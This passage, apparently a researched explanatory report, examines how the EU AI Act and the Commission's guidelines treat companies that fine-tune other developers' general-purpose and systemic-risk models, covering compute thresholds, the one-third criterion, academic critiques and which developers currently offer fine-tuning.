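# Whether the most powerful AI models will be open to fine-tuning, and what that means for the EU AI Act

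## What fine-tuning is and which models count as systemic-risk models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. One of its chapters covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It puts extra duties on the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. Whether those duties reach anyone else depends mainly on whether outsiders can fine-tune these models, that is, train them further on their own data. Luca Bertuzzi wrote in *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, published in June 2024 by the regulatory news service MLex, that it remained to be seen how many systemic-risk models would be open to fine-tuning.

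Bertuzzi had reason to ask, because in the last technical meetings on the law, negotiators had added a sentence to its preamble limiting the duties of anyone who modifies or fine-tunes a model to that modification. The sentence limits those duties, but it also implies that people who fine-tune models have some, and European companies had heard throughout the negotiations that the chapter would apply only to companies like OpenAI, Mistral and Google DeepMind. Meanwhile, as Bertuzzi pointed out, the most successful companies had been closing up their models, which left those further down the chain with little influence. The question became more pressing when the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, which Bertuzzi covered in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

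### Weights, pre-training and fine-tuning

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through a long series of multiplications with the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets the weights by comparing the model's prediction with the token that actually followed, adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this across trillions of tokens.

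Pre-training is the first long training run. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes it in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities. Fine-tuning continues the training with new data or feedback. Developers do a lot of fine-tuning before release, because a model that has only been pre-trained just continues text and makes a poor assistant. The Commission treats any further development by the original provider (the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name) as part of the same model's lifecycle, but different considerations apply when someone else modifies the model.

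Take a water company that wants a model to draft replies to its customers' letters. It has several ways to go about it:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the company collects 5,000 old letters together with the replies its best staff wrote, and training makes replies of that sort more probable. This works well for tone, layout and routine cases.
- Reinforcement fine-tuning suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one. The model produces several drafts in response to a billing complaint, a grader (perhaps a small program that recalculates the bill) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.
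- Continued pre-training uses raw text with no questions or answers in it. The company would feed in its engineering manuals, by-laws and decades of incident reports, and the model would go on predicting the next token as it did in the original run. With enough text, this can take far more computing than the other two.

Any of these methods can be used with adapters, which are small add-ons that store the change to the model. The best-known technique, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each large weight matrix. Adding the pair's product to the frozen matrix changes the model's behaviour. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a pair measuring 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 holds about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. The water company's modification therefore fits in a small file, and a hosting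 service can run many customers' adapters with a single copy of the model.

### How to count training compute

EU law sorts models largely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that went into training them. A rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight that training requires for each token. The forward pass takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, when the software works out the corrections, takes about four. The European Commission gives the formula in an annex for dense models, in which every token passes through every weight, so it counts total parameters. Many large models now send each token through only a fraction of their weights. For those,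 engineers count only the active fraction, since the total would overstate the computation several times over.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The water company then fine-tunes the model on its 5,000 pairs of letters and replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and goes through the set three times. That takes 15 million tokens and 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the original compute. The Commission's indicative threshold for treating a modifier as a provider in its own right is one third of the original compute, and the company would need nearly 7 trillion tokens to pass it. Training a small adapter instead of all the weights would save about a third of the operations at most, because every token still passes forward and backward through the frozen weights.

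Reinforcement runs use more compute than the formula indicates, because the model also has to produce the drafts. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that generates 100 private samples and keeps ten for training must count the compute behind all 100, and the same logic seems to cover discarded drafts. Providers may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and, more surprisingly, the training of a parent model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one (distillation). They may also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the average utilisation. Either way, the Commission asks for accuracy within 30 per cent, so outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a model near a threshold is above or below it.

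### Degrees of access

**Prompting only.** With the narrowest access, a customer sends text to the model and receives text back. The water company can write standing instructions, paste in its tariff sheet, add a few sample replies and connect the model to its billing database, which helps a lot for many purposes. None of this changes the weights, which stay with the developer and its cloud partners. Some developers restrict even prompting. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected and vetted partners to reduce the risk of misuse, particularly in cybercrime. This restriction doesn't show whether those partners may fine-tune the model.

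In **hosted fine-tuning**, the customer uploads examples or a grader, picks a model and adjusts a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data. The developer or a cloud company runs the training on its servers and keeps the resulting model, which the customer can use under a private name. The customer changes the model's behaviour without holding the weights. Bertuzzi's example in 2024 was the French company Mistral, whose platform let users customise both its open-source and commercial models. The host decides which models and training methods to offer. It can also inspect the data, limit the size of a training job or close the service, and a customer who has built on the service cannot simply take the finished model elsewhere.

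**Custom programmes.** A developer may also train a version of its model for a selected customer under a negotiated contract, with the developer's own engineers doing some or all of the work. These programmes can change the model much more, including through continued pre-training on large private collections of data, though the developer normally keeps the weights. Outsiders seldom see the terms. It can also be unclear who counts as the modifier, because the Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it and then markets it under its own name.

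**Downloadable weights.** Customers who download an open-weight model can change it in any way their hardware and skill allow. They can use any of the methods above as much as they like, merge the model with another, or train away its refusals. The developer cannot monitor this or recall the copies. But a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte before training begins, so fine-tuning the largest open-weight models is practical mainly for organisations with substantial computing resources.

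A model that anyone can download may still not count as open source under the Act because of its licence. A licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use or excludes companies with more than a certain number of users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

There are two routes into the class. The first is for models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Because that standard would be awkward to apply case by case, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. The invented model above, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, would just qualify. The European Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is a hundred times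 lower, at 10²³ FLOP. The Commission has the power to change the 10²⁵ figure and to add benchmarks, but its *Article 51* page, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still has the same figure.

The second route is designation, which can apply to a model below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute.

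A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will reach it. Since developers allocate computing capacity long in advance, the Commission expects them to make an estimate before the main training run starts, so notification may be due before the model is finished. The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification. It bears the burden of proof and can support its case with actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the model's design and data. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission considers that a model with strong safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The duties continue to apply while the provider contests the presumption, and end only if the Commission accepts its argument. If the Commission designated the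 model as a systemic-risk model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal.

The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve. In assessing a provider's objection, it considers the state of the art at the time of notification and how far the model exceeds the threshold. A company notifying a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would therefore have a stronger objection than one that notified the same model when few others had reached that level. The threshold for the presumption stays the same until the Commission amends it, so the number of models above it can grow even as many of them fall further behind the most advanced models.

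Critics doubt that compute is the right measure of systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'*, reported that reinforcement learning and efficiency gains were challenging the method before the rules had taken effect. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, warned that the thresholds could soon become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and smaller specialised models advance. The Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities in its guidelines. It can designate a powerful model trained with less compute than the threshold, but this is slower because officials must first notice the model and build a case, whereas developers must report models that meet the threshold.

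### What providers must do

The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the duties in two layers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities and supply information to companies that build products on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it has no base there.

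Providers of systemic-risk models must also:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Systemic risks are large-scale risks. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* names cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI, damage to fundamental rights, and nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological incidents. Providers of genuinely open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. A developer that openly releases the weights of a systemic-risk model must therefore meet every duty on both lists.

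Developers decide whether an outsider may modify a systemic-risk model, and how heavily, through the products they offer and the licences they write. Whether the law then applies to the outsider depends mainly on how much compute the modification takes. The water company could fine-tune a systemic-risk model on a hosted service, if the developer offered one, and at 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP it would still be far below the Commission's threshold. A laboratory with trillions of tokens and the chips to process them could cross the threshold, but only if a developer let it train that heavily on a systemic-risk model.

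## What the law says about someone who fine-tunes another company's model

The articles of the AI Act put duties on the providers of general-purpose models but contain no rule for a business like the water company. The Act mentions someone who further trains another developer's model only in its preamble, in two of the numbered recitals that explain the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties of their own.

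According to recital 97, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model may turn it into a new model. Under recital 109, a provider's duties after a modification should cover only that modification, and the provider could meet them by adding details of the change and of the new training data to the existing documentation. Neither recital explains when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider.

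In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a law journal article, Hacker and Holweg find that recital 109 can be read in two ways. It may concern only the original developer, who would have to document only what has changed in a later fine-tuned version. Or it may mean that anyone who fine-tunes a model can become the provider of the result. They favour the wider reading, partly because an original developer often knows nothing about its customers' fine-tuning, and partly because the recital refers to duties along the value chain, which would be pointless if the chain had only one company. They also imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on posts from the forum 4chan and releases a hateful chatbot, whose risks nobody would have to assess under the narrow reading.

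The chatbot example shows a gap, but legislators sometimes leave gaps. Article 25 of the Act, which moves a provider's duties from one company to another, covers only high-risk AI systems such as recruitment tools, so Hacker and Holweg have to extend it to models by analogy. They accept that they cannot rule out either reading and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

The European Commission has taken the wider reading and set a high threshold. Section 3.2 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers downstream modifiers, the Commission's term for people and companies that modify someone else's model. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so for now they are the closest thing to a rule.

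The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines as experience accumulates. It doesn't seem to have done so yet. On 1 May 2026 its download page still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026), in an update of 30 July 2026, gave the guidelines' publication date as 18 July 2026. The year is probably a mistake, because the day and month match the original and 18 July 2026 was a Saturday. It is still possible that the Commission revised the guidelines that summer.

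### Who counts as the modifier

Section 3.2 applies to companies that are neither the original provider nor acting on its behalf. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, identifies this as one of the points on which the final text is more explicit. If a developer doubled the training compute of its own model after release, the Commission would still consider it the same model, with the same continuing duties.

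Hosted fine-tuning makes it harder to tell who is modifying the model. A footnote to section 3.2 leaves the question to case-by-case assessment and adds that an important factor may be who controls the weights, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API". An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers.

When the water company fine-tunes a model on its letters through a hosted service, the developer keeps the changed weights. The developer therefore counts as the modifier if control is the only test. The fine-tuned version would then presumably be part of the original model's lifecycle, so the developer's existing duties would cover it and the one-third criterion would not apply.

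But the water company chose the data and the purpose. If it sold the result to other utilities under its own name, it would closely resemble a company that has had a model developed, which the Act's definition treats as a provider. The footnote allows either answer, since control of the weights only "may be" an important factor. The answer makes no difference for a job this small, but it would matter a great deal in a custom programme where a customer pays a developer to further train a model on trillions of tokens and never receives the weights. The position is also unclear when a cloud company hosts another developer's closed model, because control is divided between them. It is much clearer when a company downloads an open-weight model and trains it on its own machines, because that company controls the weights.

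### From significant change to one third of the compute

The Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be a provider only if they significantly change how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. This follows the reasoning in the *Blue Guide*, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

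A significant change in any one of these would be enough. For instance, further training on a huge collection of biology papers might raise both a model's capabilities in biology and the risk of misuse without much changing the range of tasks it can do (its generality). The guidelines provide an "indicative criterion" rather than a scale for measuring such changes. Under this criterion, the modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model.

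For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission counts as training compute only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a systemic-risk model, it counts cumulative compute, which also includes work such as generating private synthetic data. If the developer of a systemic-risk model produced a lot of its own training data, the threshold for anyone who modifies that model is therefore higher than the training runs alone would suggest.

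Developers often don't disclose their compute figures, so section 3.2 provides two fallback figures. They apply only if the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modifier uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, the modifier uses a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

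### An example with numbers

By the rule of thumb, training a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of the systemic-risk threshold. The line for fine-tuning is a third of that, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A publisher that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 800 novels, uses 6 × 50 billion × 100 million = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The line is 100,000 times that amount.

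The comparison gets simpler when the modifier trains all the weights of the same model in the ordinary way. The six and the number of parameters appear on both sides and cancel out:

6 × parameters × new tokens > ⅓ × 6 × parameters × original tokens

new tokens > ⅓ × original tokens

The publisher would have to train the model on more than 10 trillion tokens, counting repeats. That would mean going through its 800 novels 100,000 times.

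The threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model. The table shows the publisher's fine-tuning job, still 100 million tokens, on three hypothetical models of different sizes.

| Active parameters | Original training tokens | Original compute (FLOP) | One-third line (FLOP) | Publisher's compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed to reach the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 5 trillion |
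| 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 10 trillion |
| 400 billion | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 13.3 trillion |

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. A single absolute figure would therefore treat the same fine-tuning job differently depending on the size of the model. If the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP for every model, someone modifying the 400-billion-parameter model would reach it after about 420 billion tokens, equal to around one per cent of the original training data. Someone modifying the smallest model would need nearly 21 trillion tokens, more than the developer used to train it.

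This justifies a threshold that rises with the number of parameters, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should also rise with the number of tokens in the original run. Two models might each have 50 billion active parameters, with one trained on 15 trillion tokens and the other on 30 trillion. A company that trains each of them on the same 6 trillion new tokens uses the same compute on each, 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It becomes a provider of the first model, where the threshold is 5 trillion tokens, but not of the second, where it is 10 trillion. A model trained on more tokens may take more data to change, but the Commission doesn't make that argument.

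The fallbacks also don't always match the original criterion. If the publisher could not find out or estimate the compute used to train the 50-billion-parameter model, its line would drop from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which an ambitious continued pre-training project could reach with about 110 billion tokens. For a systemic-risk model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the fallback is a tenth of the true line. The fallback can also be too high. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic-risk model even if its developer used only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who modified that model without knowing this figure could use more compute than its developer did and still be below the fallback.

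A modifier therefore has a good reason to look for a credible estimate of the compute used to train the original model, since knowing it usually raises the threshold. The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent in either direction, which makes estimating easier but leaves borderline cases open to argument.

### Adding to a model in stages

A company can modify a model heavily in several steps, and the guidelines have no rule for adding them up. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that a company whose separate modifications together use a third of the original compute may have met the guidelines' criterion. It points to the Act's emphasis on cumulative compute and advises companies to keep a running total. It is harder to say what happens if five companies each add a tenth of the original compute in turn. None of them would meet the criterion, though their modifications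 would together use half the original compute.

The draft guidelines that the European Commission (2025) consulted on that spring would have dealt with part of this problem. According to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become a provider under the draft if the modification pushed the total compute, including the original model's, past 10²⁵ FLOP. They liked this rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting a model's development between them.

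Section 3.2 of the final guidelines has no such rule. If a modifier spends 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the invented model, the cumulative total rises to 1.05 × 10²⁵. That is above the threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk, but the modifier has used only half the compute that would make it a provider. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider if it found a significant change in the model's capabilities or systemic risk. To do that, it would have to notice the modification and then show from the facts that the change was significant.

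### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on a reduced version of a provider's duties. Under section 3.2.1 of the guidelines, its technical documentation only has to cover the modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training content only have to cover the data it has added. It must also appoint a representative in the EU if it has no base there.

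Section 3.2.2 covers modifiers of systemic-risk models. If such a modifier becomes a provider, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, which makes it a systemic-risk model. The modifier must notify the Commission by the same two-week deadline as an original developer, with an estimate of the compute and an explanation of how it calculated the estimate. It then has the same systemic-risk duties as any other provider of a systemic-risk model. It can probably contest the presumption on the same terms as an original developer, since both notify under the same article.

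The guidelines explain how to reduce the documentation duties but not the systemic-risk duties, though Recital 109 should limit both. In practice, it is difficult to see how a laboratory could evaluate the dangers from its own 10 trillion tokens of training separately from those of the model it started with. If a fine-tuned model helps someone attack a power grid, that ability may come from both the original training and the fine-tuning.

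The Commission justifies these duties by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should allow for them in its own assessment. Orrick's lawyers reach a similar conclusion because the guidelines don't address who is responsible for modifications below the threshold. In their reading, responsibility seems to stay with the original provider, even for changes it had no part in.

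That is difficult for the original provider, because the Act doesn't oblige modifiers to tell it anything. Orrick suggests filling this gap by contract. A provider could require its customers to report modifications promptly, accept audits and compensate it for any fine their changes cause. A developer that releases weights under an open-source licence has much less freedom to do this, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models depend on a licence that lets anyone modify the model, subject only to proportionate safety restrictions. The developer of an open-weight model in the systemic-risk class doesn't get those exemptions anyway, so it would lose less by adding conditions. It would still have to find anyone who broke them.

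A company may also become a provider through branding. Orrick's lawyers think this can happen when a licensee puts a modified model on the market under its own name, even if the modification is below the threshold. Hacker and Holweg would also apply the rule to an unmodified model. In their example, a firm that gives its staff a tool based on GPT-4 becomes a provider if it calls the tool "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it uses a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". They draw this from the Act's rule on rebranding high-risk systems, which doesn't mention general-purpose models, so it is more a cautious reading than an established one.

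### Why the Commission set the line so high

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking" and expects that more modifiers may become providers as they use more compute. In its FAQ, the Commission says that people who modify models become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and that the high threshold is meant to let most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

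These are officials' expectations about the market, and neither document includes a count of modifications or the name of a company above the threshold. Legal text can establish who would be bound, such as a laboratory that fine-tuned the hypothetical 50-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens. Finding out whether any such laboratory exists would take information about products, budgets and training runs.

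The Commission also wanted a criterion that companies could check for themselves. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which the Commission considers reasonably easy to estimate. A spokesperson also called the 10²³ FLOP threshold fairly straightforward to apply in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The one-third criterion is harder to apply, because a company needs to know about the original model's training run as well as its own.

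The Commission chose a third because it expects a model modified with that much compute to show a significant change. It adds that so much training will usually have involved a lot of new data, which justifies the copyright and transparency duties. These reasons support binding modifiers above the threshold, but they don't show that modifiers below it have changed the model little, and the main criticisms of the criterion concern those modifiers.

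### Measuring behaviour instead

One alternative is to assess how differently the model behaves after the change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might be done, either by testing behaviour directly or by predicting the change from facts about the modification, such as its compute. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

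For direct testing, the researchers prefer to compare capability profiles. A profile scores a model on broad abilities, based on how difficult a task it can handle. They use four abilities, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) lists as attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The regulator would add up how much the modified model's scores differ from the original's on each ability, whether the score rose or fell.

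Suppose a model scores 4, 5, 3 and 4 before fine-tuning and 4, 4.5, 3 and 5.5 afterwards. It lost half a point in comprehension and gained one and a half in reasoning, so the distance is 2. If the threshold were 1.5, this would be a new model. If a second round of fine-tuning lowered comprehension by another half point and raised reasoning by one more, the total distance would be 3.5, the sum of 2 and 1.5. Distances add up as long as successive changes affect different abilities or move the same ability in the same direction. The method would therefore give regulators a way to deal with modifications made in stages, which the guidelines lack.

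The other direct test compares the two models' answers question by question. Both take the same multiple-choice tests, and the researchers record the probability that each model gives to every option. From these they calculate a measure called chance-adjusted probability agreement:

agreement score = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models pick the same option. Chance agreement is the level expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. If observed agreement is 0.7 and chance agreement is 0.4, the score is (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would.

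The two tests can give opposite results. If a fine-tuned model gets different questions right but succeeds just as often at every level of difficulty, its agreement score falls and its profile stays the same. If it answers everything as before up to a certain difficulty and then does far better on the next level, its profile changes even though few of its answers do.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the Act defines a general-purpose model by its wide range of tasks, and a profile captures broad changes. But a model that has become much better at only a few tasks might not count as new. This matters for systemic risk, which may come from one narrow skill, such as designing a pathogen. A model may also keep the same abilities but become more likely to use them harmfully. The researchers suggest adding a profile of such tendencies and leave the details for later work.

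Their second approach is to look for proxies that are easier to measure: the cost of the modification, its compute, the amount and variety of data, or the size of the change to the weights. The one-third criterion is one such proxy. To test a proxy, they propose choosing one modification method, systematically varying its settings across several models, and measuring how much each profile changes. If the proxy predicted those changes well enough, a regulator could set a threshold on it.

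They report no results from such experiments and leave the choice of threshold to policymakers, but they give reasons to doubt that compute alone will predict much. Low-rank adaptation needs less compute than full fine-tuning, so the same behavioural change can take different amounts of compute. Adding skills to a model is also much harder than removing them.

Their framework shows how the Commission might have tested the figure of a third, though it doesn't prove the figure wrong. Neither the study nor the guidelines contains an experiment that would favour a third over a tenth or a half. One argument for the Commission's approach is that a company can work out its compute before it starts training, but can test the new model's behaviour only afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that direct testing may be moderately burdensome, and for the water company it could easily cost more than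 the fine-tuning.

### Adding a check for risk

Hacker and Holweg propose a compute and consequence scanning test, which would keep the one-third line and add a second way of becoming a provider. A company that modifies a model would first compare its compute with the line. If it was below, it would still have to assess what might go wrong, with methods from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect they are. If the modification created major new risks, the company would become a provider regardless of how much compute it had used.

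They base their case on research in which very small amounts of fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly. They reject two simpler rules. Treating every fine-tuned model as new until tests show otherwise would fit the Act's focus on risk but would overwhelm small companies. Relying on compute alone would spare those companies but miss dangerous modifications. They accept that a one-third compute threshold may look too high, but find it justifiable if a risk check always accompanies it.

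Under the proposed test, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally raise no concern, while fine-tuning on hate speech would. The proposal is also more graduated than the Commission's presumption, because a modifier would take on the systemic-risk duties only if the new danger was systemic. Otherwise, it would have only the ordinary provider's duties.

The test is harder to apply to everyday cases. One of Hacker and Holweg's examples is a model that falsely accuses a real person of a crime after being fine-tuned on news reports. They think a scan would have revealed the danger because the reports contained personal data, so the company would count as a provider. The water company's letters are full of customers' names and unpaid bills, so a careful scan might flag them too. A routine fine-tuning job of 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would then bring documentation duties that the Commission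 meant to spare such companies. Because the modifier carries out the scan itself, it has an incentive to scan carelessly and find nothing.

Hacker and Holweg are closer to the Commission's position than they appear, because they were responding to the consultation draft. The final guidelines already make a significant change in systemic risk a ground for treating a modifier as a provider, with compute only as an indication. They still disagree about who has to look for the risk. Hacker and Holweg would make every modifier check, whereas under the guidelines a company below the one-third compute threshold can reasonably assume that it is not a provider until the Commission tells it otherwise. The FAQ encourages that assumption by describing the threshold as if it were the whole test.

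Hacker and Holweg would also apply their scan to changes that involve no training, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. They say this would normally be harmless, but that connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files could make a company a provider. Sun and colleagues, who screened almost 900 academic papers for definitions of AI models and systems, propose that a model consists only of its trained parameters and architecture. Under that definition, document search is part of the system around the model, so rules about modified models wouldn't apply to it. The Commission comes close to this view when it writes that modifications typically involve training on additional data.

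### Two companies that left the weights alone

Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guest post by compliance practitioners on artificialintelligenceact.eu, argue that the one-third threshold is of limited use. It may miss modifications that need little compute but affect a model's risks, and downstream companies may struggle to measure it without information from the original developer. The fallbacks partly address the second problem, though they are stricter in most cases, and they don't address the first.

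Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The practitioners also point out that someone who heavily modified one of those models in the meantime could have had duties straight away, including adding to documentation that the original provider had not yet needed to write.

They describe two real companies. An IT service provider sells a platform of chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which it has adapted with prompts and retrieval from its clients' documents. It distributes the platform under a new name and was unsure whether that made it a model provider. It decided it wasn't, because its changes were very limited and didn't significantly affect the model's risk. The answer might have been different under Hacker and Holweg's rule on branding, depending on the name. The other company, Unique AI, is Swiss, and its software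 agents do investment research and customer checks for banks and insurers. It also uses OpenAI's models without altering them, and based on a legal opinion, it regards itself as a distributor for most of its clients.

Neither company changed any weights, so their cases don't test the one-third criterion. But they suggest how much uncertainty there is even well below that threshold, where a company with no plans to train anything may still pay for legal advice. Endal and colleagues offer two ways to handle this uncertainty. A pragmatic company assumes that it has a provider's duties only if it has clearly changed the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or has passed the compute threshold. A conservative company documents every adaptation as if the duties applied. The IT provider, which took advice from the compliance firm of one of the post's writers, chose the conservative approach and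 keeps records of its platform's design that its developers would need anyway.

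## What closed developers let customers fine-tune

If the IT provider or Unique AI wanted to fine-tune a closed model today, it would have few to choose from. OpenAI is shutting down its own fine-tuning service. Google lets any cloud customer fine-tune its faster, cheaper Gemini models. Microsoft lets customers it approves fine-tune GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Google documents a way to fine-tune its newest generation of models, GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

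| Developer | Strongest model sold | Strongest model open to fine-tuning | Kind of fine-tuning | Who may use it | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on its own platform | GPT-6 generation, including GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-4.1 | Supervised | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | 18 November 2026 |
| Google, on its own cloud | Gemini 4 generation, including Argon and Carbon | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Supervised | Any cloud customer | 26 November 2026 |
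| Microsoft, selling OpenAI's models | GPT-5.4 or later | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Customers Microsoft approves | 30 May 2026 |
| Microsoft, selling its own models | MAI-Thinking-1 (private preview) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (newest on Google's cloud) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | 26 November 2026, models sold only |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 (newest on Google's cloud) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | 26 November 2026, models sold only |
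| Meta | Muse Wonder, Muse Ember and Muse Spark 1.3 (previews on Google's cloud) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | 26 November 2026, models sold only |
| Amazon (Nova) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | – |
| Mistral | Not checked | Not checked, apart from the small Ministral-3B on Microsoft's cloud | Not checked | Not checked | – |

"Not checked" means only that. Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Amazon and Mistral may or may not let customers fine-tune their strongest models.

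### OpenAI, from GPT-3.5 to the withdrawal

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 to self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023, so customers could upload examples and start a training job without negotiating a contract. In a later post about new fine-tuning features, OpenAI said that thousands of organisations had since trained hundreds of thousands of models. Some customers had already fine-tuned the older GPT-3 models. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of the models and services it retires, the company shut down that earlier fine-tuning service on 4 January 2024, along with every model trained on it. Those customers had to train again on a newer base model.

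Reinforcement fine-tuning came next. In 2025, after a trial with selected customers, OpenAI offered it on o4-mini, a small reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The announcement, *Fine-tuning updates*, called this the first chance to fine-tune an OpenAI reasoning model. It also said the method had improved tax and accounting work at Accordance, one of the trial customers, by 40 per cent, but that figure comes from a product launch, not an independent test. Only organisations that OpenAI had verified could use the method, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. Every paying customer could use supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 nano, then OpenAI's fastest and cheapest model.

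OpenAI never extended its public fine-tuning offer to a newer generation of models. In June 2026, its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide listed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide listed only o4-mini. All four models have version dates from April 2025. Neither guide listed a GPT-5 model, although GPT-5 had been on sale for ten months.

By then OpenAI had started to close the service. In an email that one customer posted under the title *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, it announced that it was winding down both the fine-tuning platform and the API. OpenAI set out three steps:

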